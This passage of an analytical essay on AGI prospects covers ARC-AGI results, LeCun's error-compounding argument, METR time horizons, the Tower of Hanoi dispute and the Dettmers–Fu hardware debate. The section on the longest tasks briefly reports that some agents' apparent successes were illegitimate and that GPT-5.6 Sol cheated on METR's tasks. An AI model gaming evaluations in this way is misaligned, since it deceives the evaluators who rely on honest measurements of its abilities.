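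ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may involve several interacting rules, or the right rule may depend on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle, but the leading models scored in the low single digits in percentage terms. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent.

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with short games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while the best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

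A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model the contents of the screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, so the foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score for comparisons with other models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long inputs.

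The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The harness does account for the difference between the two scores, but if the features only manage the record of earlier play, the model still had to work out each game's rules. The difference suggests that many of the model's failures with the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already found out. That is a real weakness, but engineers seem able to fix it without a new kind of network.

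Chollet can reply that some of the progress comes from practice on similar material. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, whereas most people can solve the puzzles without having seen any before. Better scores therefore do not prove that models now learn as efficiently as people. Chollet has also said that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation devised such tasks in 2025 and again in 2026, but models took less time to score well on each new set. A model first exceeded 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, on ARC-AGI-2 after eleven months, and on ARC-AGI-3, with the more helpful harness, after six months.

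### Do small errors ruin long answers?

LeCun's argument is about length. At a seminar at New York University, he presented 67 slides in which he called language models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

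P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.001 chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than 0.01 per cent of the time. Training can reduce this chance, but LeCun says it cannot eliminate the problem while models generate text one token at a time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that the argument assumes errors are independent and cannot be corrected. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The assumption that models cannot recover from errors seems even less realistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that models routinely write coherent texts of thousands of tokens and sometimes correct themselves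 partway through. A programming agent can also run its code, read the error message and fix the mistake.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. If the system notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the probability of success becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If e is still 0.001 but the system repairs 99 per cent of its errors, it gets an answer of 10,000 tokens right about 90 per cent of the time. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length, so the system will fail at a long enough task, but so will a person. LeCun's argument therefore needs evidence that models rarely repair their errors.

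One reason to expect poor generalisation is that a system trained only on examples of correct behaviour never learns how to recover from a mistake. This is a good objection to training on finished text alone. In reinforcement learning, however, the model learns from its own successful attempts, including some in which it made a mistake and recovered.

### What time horizons reveal

Tests on long tasks provide some evidence about how failures accumulate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR first times skilled people on each task, mostly in software. An agent then tries each task about six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length and finds where it crosses 50 or 80 per cent. A two-hour horizon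 therefore refers to the time people take on a task, not the time the agent takes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50 per cent horizon h is its half-life:

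S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula puts the 80 per cent horizon at t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322h, where h is the 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which was close enough given the noise. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The formula is much like LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

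The formula did much worse with Claude Opus 4.5. METR put the model's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, in a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. A constant failure rate would then imply an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR gave only 27. METR's curve implies that the model fails 20 per cent of 27-minute tasks, whereas the formula predicts about 6 per cent. The model did better than predicted on long tasks, with the curve implying about 33 per cent success at 16 hours, compared with 10 per cent for a constant failure rate.

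METR has since enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the revised figures for recent models as of October 2026. The middle column of the table gives the result of applying Ord's formula to the 50 per cent horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
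| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

The figures for any one model are noisy. For example, METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the predicted 95 minutes. But all six horizons are shorter than the formula predicts, so a constant failure rate does not seem to fit the data.

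### Do agents recover, or do tasks differ?

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the overall time scale and κ determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

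A falling curve may mean that an agent which survives the early stages has understood the task and can deal with later problems. That would contradict LeCun's view that errors accumulate. But the curve can also fall when no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because some tasks suit it better than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 73 per cent of one-hour tasks overall. If its failure rate were constant across all tasks, it would complete 28 per cent of four-hour tasks, but it completes 45 per cent, nearly all of them from the half with the longer half-life. Its failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant on each task.

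METR's data contain large differences of this kind. Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, which were mostly about cybersecurity, but on about half of those that take four to 16 hours. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, METR says that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent. Agents evidently differ a lot from people in what they find difficult, so the time a task takes people is a rough guide to whether an agent will complete it.

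Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that when the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, failure rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each task can all produce the same METR-type curve. For Opus 4.5 the original ratio was 27 to 289, or about a tenth, so the gap between the two horizons is not evidence that the model recovered from its mistakes.

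Repeated attempts at a task can help show whether the failure rate rises as the task goes on. If the rate is constant within every task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If both attempts succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises within tasks. Zhao found signs of a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data, as one would expect if errors compound. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people. Zhao relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and the analysis assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one continued for more time, which cannot be tested with METR's data. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

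Errors may well compound within tasks, and LeCun is right that the error rate e never reaches zero, but agents' failure rate has fallen rapidly from one model to the next. The 50 per cent horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later.

Much useful work needs 99 per cent reliability, and nobody knows how far current agents are from it on long tasks. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but on Hamilton's, the tasks that agents can complete 99 per cent of the time are only a twentieth as long as on METR's.

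Performance on the longest tasks has also become harder to measure. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimated horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

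### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested long chains of steps more directly by giving reasoning models puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move.

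On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the success rate of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near this point the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens, although they had not reached their token limit. Even when the Apple researchers gave the models a correct procedure to follow, the models failed at about the same size. One might expect a model that understood the rules to apply them to ten disks as well as to five.

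*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test did not distinguish reasoning from writing out a very long answer. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so even at five tokens a move it would take more than 160,000 tokens. In a preliminary test, several of the models instead wrote a short program that printed the solution, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. They had evidently learned the general method, although the puzzle is famous and its solution appears in many textbooks.

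The other main objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and the boat the Apple researchers used, so the failures on those versions are not evidence about the models' abilities. The Apple researchers replied that the models had already failed on smaller versions.

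*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests, and its results partly supported each side. The models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable versions. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not the only problem.

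The remaining weakness is probably that models make slips when carrying out a procedure they know. To have an even chance of listing all 32,767 moves correctly without checking them, a model could average no more than about one error in 47,000 moves. Most people could not do that either, and would write a program or at least use real disks. Agents can also run programs. The puzzles are therefore good evidence that models in 2025 were unreliable at long calculations without tools, but weak evidence that they cannot apply a rule beyond the cases they have seen.

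### Networks that stop learning

Unlike a new employee, who gradually learns how a company works, which customers are difficult and which mistakes to avoid, a language model usually starts every conversation with the same weights. It can read notes from earlier conversations, but it does not otherwise gain experience. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. It is hard to add partly because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before.

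METR's tasks do not test this ability much. They are self-contained, and METR compares the people who attempt them to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project. An agent that matches a new hire at an eight-hour task may still be much worse than someone who has worked on the project for three years.

A machine that learns continually would be as adaptable as a person only if it also learned efficiently, in Chollet's sense. Suppose a person learns to avoid a mistake after two corrections. A system that needed 200 could in theory learn the same job, but no manager would correct it that many times.

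Sublime includes a related kind of memory among the requirements for AGI, and gives several reasons why current neural networks are a poor basis for it. One is that a network's inputs and outputs have a fixed form, which can't be changed without retraining the network. He concludes that an AI could never connect to systems it was not designed to use. This does not follow, because outputs with a fixed form can have many different effects. For example, a language model only produces tokens, but some sequences of tokens are commands that can operate almost any software.

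Sublime also argues that training needs a differentiable objective, meaning a score that changes smoothly as the weights change, and that many tasks have no such score. But reinforcement learning can use a score that does not change smoothly, such as whether a program passed its tests. AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's examples, learned from whether it won or lost.

Sublime's third reason is that repeated training brings diminishing returns. He uses L to measure how far the problems a network can solve extend beyond its training examples. He assumes that, for a given network and type of problem, L approaches zero as the examples increase, so improvement eventually stops. This may well be true, but it does not determine where improvement stops. AlphaGo Zero presumably has a limit too, yet it plays far better than the best humans. Developers also regularly replace their networks, although, as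 he says, they then have to start training again.

The lack of continual learning is a more serious problem than any of these. In the popular picture, a single machine learns from its experience and becomes steadily more capable. Current models improve mostly when a company trains a new version, and between versions they depend on notes and long inputs. GPT-6 Astra's better result with OpenAI's harness suggests that notes and long inputs can work well for a few hours of play, but nobody has shown that they can replace years of experience in a job.

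### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of generalisation because training data cannot contain answers that nobody has found. In late 2025, some critics still argued that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any science.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. They know the answers, so the problems are new to the models but not unsolved. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and it later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. By then Epoch had corrected the collection after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable, but the corrections could explain only a small part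 of the improvement.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems that researchers still work on, and early claims that AI had solved some of them were unreliable. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks the problems, explained that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. He had listed those problems as open only because he did not know of a solution. A stronger result came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 produced an argument for problem 728, which is about factorials, and another AI system turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

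In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim and that the result is new. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so these should count as unverified until other mathematicians have examined them.

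If even a modest share of these results is both correct and new, models can do more than repeat their training data. But mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, because there is a great deal of written material to learn from and a computer can check answers, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A computer cannot check a hospital manager's decisions in the same way. Success in mathematics therefore does not show that models would learn equally well where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

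### Would AGI need a new paradigm?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of these, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (using larger networks, more data and more computation) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The result is good evidence that confidence in scaling was not the majority view, but it is harder to use as a forecast. Most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath came after the survey. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Someone who thought in 2025 that models would need much more reinforcement learning, better memory and tool use might have answered "unlikely" without being surprised by the systems of 2026.

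LeCun still held this view in September 2026, when he told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He advocates systems that learn to predict changes in the world's important features rather than in every detail, and that plan by comparing the likely results of their actions. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brains learn, argues that a system cannot acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people. Human text contains the results of years of learning, but copying those results is not the same as having a procedure that keeps producing new ones.

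The other side replies that current models also learn by reinforcement, and that companies stop this learning before release partly because one fixed model is cheaper to run and easier to test than millions of different ones. If so, continual learning may be mainly an engineering problem. Byrnes doubts this, and neither side has a decisive experiment. A convincing test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for a year, without its makers training a new version, and check whether it improved as much as a person.

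AGI could still be near even if it needs a new idea. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was one of several problems that would take about a decade to solve. Past delays between an idea and its major results vary too widely to support any one estimate. Researchers popularised the standard method of training neural networks in 1986, and 26 years passed before a network labelled ImageNet's photographs well enough to transform the field. By contrast, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3 three years later. AI companies now have far more researchers and computers than anyone had in 1986, so they could probably develop a good idea quickly, but it is much harder to predict when somebody will have one.

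## Does computing hardware leave enough room for further progress?

AI companies are spending enormous sums on the assumption that more computing power will keep improving their models. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks it will stop doing so very soon. Van Rooij and colleagues considered how many steps learning would take on any computer, whereas Dettmers considers the computers that companies can build and pay for. He is an expert on running neural networks with less memory. His argument, published in December 2025 as *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, runs roughly as follows.

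1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to the place where it does the arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much cheaper but help much less with moving the data.
2. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, in AI as in other fields.
3. Chips used to improve exponentially, which kept the cost of progress under control. But their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and since then manufacturers have only added features that help once, such as storing numbers in fewer bits.
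4. Better ways of connecting chips within racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Scaling therefore has one or perhaps two years left, after which further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

If he is right, the systems of late 2027 will be about as good as this approach can produce, and the approach will not lead to artificial general intelligence or sudden self-improvement as popularly portrayed. But his argument is about present technology. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows general intelligence that needs very little power.

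Dettmers has a more demanding definition of AGI than most companies, because he thinks a true AGI would have to do physical work, which he calls the largest economic sector. He says robots improve with data much as language models do, but their data cost far more to collect. He expects robots to have little effect, because factories already use specialised machines and the remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, are not worth automating. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about the size of the sector, since nursing and building are also physical work, and people pay a great deal for them. His argument about robots also doesn't apply to the usual definition of AGI, which covers only intellectual tasks.

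### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer whose memory is separate from the unit that does the arithmetic. Most computers still have this design. Data and instructions have to travel between the two parts, and if the connection is slow, the arithmetic unit has to wait. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

Dettmers uses caches, which are small stores of memory on the processor chip, to illustrate the problem. The three usual levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Moving data further also takes more energy. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip used more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

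This bottleneck severely limits language models, because an ordinary model uses all its weights to produce each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes (GB), and runs on an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Each second, the H100 can read 3.35 terabytes (TB) from its memory and perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

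- Reading the weights: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB per second ≈ 21 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds.

With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so a chip that did arithmetic ten times faster would not produce the answer any sooner.

Serving many users at once changes this, because the chip can use each weight for every user's next token before fetching another weight. The table assumes the chip can read and calculate at the same time.

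| Users | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Share of peak arithmetic | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.3% | 21 ms |
| 30 | 21 ms | 2.1 ms | 10% | 0.7 ms |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | about 100% | 0.07 ms |
| 3,000 | 21 ms | 212 ms | 100% | 0.07 ms |

With 300 users at once, each token costs about a three-hundredth as much as with one, and nobody waits longer. Beyond 300, the speed of arithmetic is the limit, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

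Real services perform worse than this because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, this record takes about 0.16 megabytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.6 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Three hundred such conversations would take about 490 GB, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory, and the weights already fill most of it. Companies therefore spread the work over many chips, which then have to exchange data.

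Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, describes the same limits in an interview transcribed in StationLM's *Reiner Pope*. An answer cannot arrive faster than the chips can read the model's weights, however much a customer pays. He also says that the fast memory beside the processor is not getting hugely better, although methods that read only part of a long conversation help a lot.

Dettmers is therefore right that moving data is often the main bottleneck. But the table also shows that engineers can ease this bottleneck several hundredfold on the same chip by arranging the work differently. It makes progress harder but doesn't determine how much more is possible.

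### Why steady gains need multiplying compute

Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gave the correct next token a higher probability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss L falls as a power of the amount of computation C used in training:

L = a · C^(−0.05),

where a is a constant. Cutting the loss by 10 per cent takes about 8 times as much computation, because 0.9^(−20) is about 8.2. A second cut of 10 per cent takes 68 times the original amount, and a third about 560 times. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Later studies revised the numbers and added a floor below which the loss cannot fall, but they also found that equal improvements require multiplying the computation.

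Better chips can reduce the cost of increasing computation. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, a company could increase its computation eightfold in six years without spending more. If chips stopped improving, it would have to spend eight times as much for the same increase. Dettmers says that AI has moved from the first situation to the second, so costs that used to grow roughly linearly now grow exponentially.

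In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so companies were paying exponentially more long before the date at which Dettmers expects scaling to end. This makes his worry about money more serious, since nobody can multiply a budget by 2.4 every year for long, but it also means that progress has already continued for years under the exponentially rising costs he describes.

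Better methods can also reduce the computation needed. Another group at Epoch estimated that the computation required to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would have the same effect as about eight times the computation. Dettmers thinks this source of progress is nearly exhausted as well, because he considers the transformer "close to physically optimal". He argues that it is efficient because it combines local calculation with a simple way of gathering distant information, but he doesn't prove that nothing much better exists.

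Dettmers's own research shows how much a model can improve without better hardware. In 2024 he worked with a small model that solved almost none of the software problems in SWE-bench. It often got function names slightly wrong when it used tools. Matching each wrong name to the nearest real one raised its success rate to 7 per cent, and making sure it finished its commands properly raised it to 14 per cent. Further changes raised it to 24 per cent, about level with GPT-4o. Dettmers distinguishes filling gaps like this, where a small model catches up with a larger one, from extending what the best models can do. But a machine would need many gaps filled to match people at every intellectual task.

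The scaling law also predicts only a model's loss, and it is unclear how loss relates to usefulness. A model whose loss falls by 10 per cent may gain no useful new abilities, or it may become able to finish a task it had always failed.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Nvidia's specifications allow a rough check of the claim that chips peaked around 2018. The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre chips at 16-bit precision, so it excludes the gains from storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits.

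| Chip | Announced | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 0.9 TB/s | 300 W |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 1.6 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 trillion | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |

The B200 does 18 times as much arithmetic as the V100 and about five times as much per watt. A V100 cost roughly $10,000, though prices vary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a chip from the B200's family, Blackwell, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, performance per dollar also rose about fivefold.

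Dettmers's list of one-off features includes 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply blocks of numbers together) and high-bandwidth memory. The V100 already had all three in 2017, so they can't account for most of this difference. The claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 therefore seems to be false for these chips.

The table supports him better on memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Bandwidth rose ninefold while arithmetic speed rose eighteenfold, so a B200 has to do about twice as many operations with each byte it reads to run at full speed. Bandwidth per watt rose less than threefold. But memory is still improving. Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 22 TB a second for Rubin, the generation it began shipping in 2026, which would cut the time to read the 70-billion-weight model from 21 milliseconds to about 3.

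Dettmers is also right that lower precision cannot help forever. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data a chip has to move, and going to 4 halves it again. Some engineers expect networks to end up at around 2 bits per weight, but there is little room below that. His own research suggests that the best formats are already in use, and that any others will improve either memory use or arithmetic efficiency only by worsening the other.

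### How much of the hardware goes unused?

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is also vice-president of kernels at Together AI, which sells AI computing. Kernels are the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on a chip. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 per cent of a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and models answering users often reach less than 10 per cent.

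These figures suggest a lot of room for improvement, but not all of it is easy to use. In the example above, a chip serving 30 users reaches only about 10 per cent of its peak because it is waiting for data from memory. In that case, low utilisation results from the bottleneck that worries Dettmers, and better programming helps only if it gets more work out of each read from memory.

Speculative decoding is one way to do this. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model needs one 21-millisecond reading of its weights for every three tokens instead of for every one. The answer is as good as before because the large model rejects any prediction that does not fit its own probabilities.

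Suppose engineers raised utilisation in training from 20 to 60 per cent, which would be very good. They would get three times as much computation from the same chips, and Kaplan's formula implies that this would lower the loss by about 5 per cent. Epoch has estimated that the computation in the largest training runs grew by four to five times a year, so a threefold gain is less than one year of that growth. Fu's point is a good answer to a forecast of one or two years. But better utilisation is itself a one-off gain, so it doesn't answer the claim that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources.

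Fu also calls today's models lagging indicators, because they were built on older hardware. When Fu wrote, clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to affect the models people could use. At 20 per cent utilisation, 100,000 B200s would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly 20 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The delay occurs because, as Nesov explains in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, there are too few of a new chip at first to serve a larger model to all of a company's users. It makes sense to train the larger model on those first chips and release it once there are enough to run it.

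The two men discussed their disagreement in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. According to the episode's description, Dettmers still argued that moving data limits progress, while Fu argued that better software could still improve performance a great deal. Their views were closer on the practical questions of how useful AI is and how widely people adopt it, and both recommended using agents with clear instructions and human judgement. Fu thought agents had become good enough to help write kernels, which he regarded as one of the hardest programming jobs.

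Dettmers was almost as enthusiastic. Nine days earlier he had written that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text, and that an AI model had produced over 95 per cent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his spoken remarks. But he had also spent more than 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, then timed himself and found that ordinary Gmail was faster. Both men therefore think AI is already very useful for some work. That does not settle whether AGI will arrive, and they still disagree about how much further hardware can take AI.

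### What can a comparison with the brain show?

Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough energy to support two larger brains. Even if he is right, that limit comes from digestion and pregnancy, so it does not apply to machines. A data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain, so the useful question is how much computation a machine would need to do what a brain does.

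The best-known attempt to answer it is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In one of his methods, he estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After considering other methods too, he thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

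An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts. The table shows what each estimate would require if H100s ran at their peak rate.

| Operations per second to match a brain | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | one-hundredth of a chip | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 700 megawatts |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, the chip matches the brain's speed but uses 35 times as much power. By the lowest estimate, the chip is more efficient than the brain, and by the highest, matching the brain would take 35 million times as much power as the brain uses. This range is too wide to show either that hardware is far from sufficient or that it is already good enough.

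It also counts only arithmetic. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 TB, the memory of about 1,250 H100s. A machine might therefore need far more chips for memory than for arithmetic, which is the kind of problem Dettmers emphasises. But a program might need far less than one byte per synapse.

Having enough hardware also does not mean having the right program. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, or about a billion seconds. GPT-4's training probably took about 20 times as many, but GPT-4 did not learn to do everything a 30-year-old can. Either Carlsmith's figure is too low, or present training methods use computation much less efficiently than brains do, or both.

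In an earlier essay about the brain, Dettmers (2015) compared a single nerve cell to a whole convolutional network and concluded that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations a second. From this he argued that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, Steven Byrnes denied that running the brain's algorithms takes that much computation, but he did not discuss Dettmers's claims about how slowly computers would improve. In December 2025 Byrnes added that he no longer endorsed many details of his introductory section but was more confident than ever in his criticism of the estimate.

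The estimate supports Dettmers's conclusion only if it is a lower bound, and it is very hard to show that no program could do the same job with less work. A detailed simulation of the electrical currents in a pocket calculator would take billions of operations to add two numbers, but any computer can add them in one. Similarly, if part of the brain uses a roundabout method to calculate something, a programmer may know a quicker one. Dettmers also assumed that nerve cells fire 200 times a second, but the average is probably nearer once a second. Changing only that figure to once a second would reduce his estimate about 200-fold.

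In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI. He assumed that somebody already knew how to build one and had spent a few years making it efficient, and his estimate did not cover training. Since nobody has such a program, his figure is a judgement about brains and algorithms that no one can yet test.

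Even the 2015 estimate no longer looks out of reach. A B200 performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them could perform at most 4.5 × 10²⁰, nearly half of what Dettmers said a brain needs. The chips might not be able to exchange data fast enough to work together as a brain does, but the amount of arithmetic required is no longer a reason to expect a wait until the next century.

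### The forecast so far

The second year of Dettmers's forecast ends in December 2027, so the forecast could still come true. But he also wrote that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau and that the gains from scaling in 2025 were not impressive, so the results of 2026 are a partial test of his view.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index shows no plateau. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last increase is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch's reported trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

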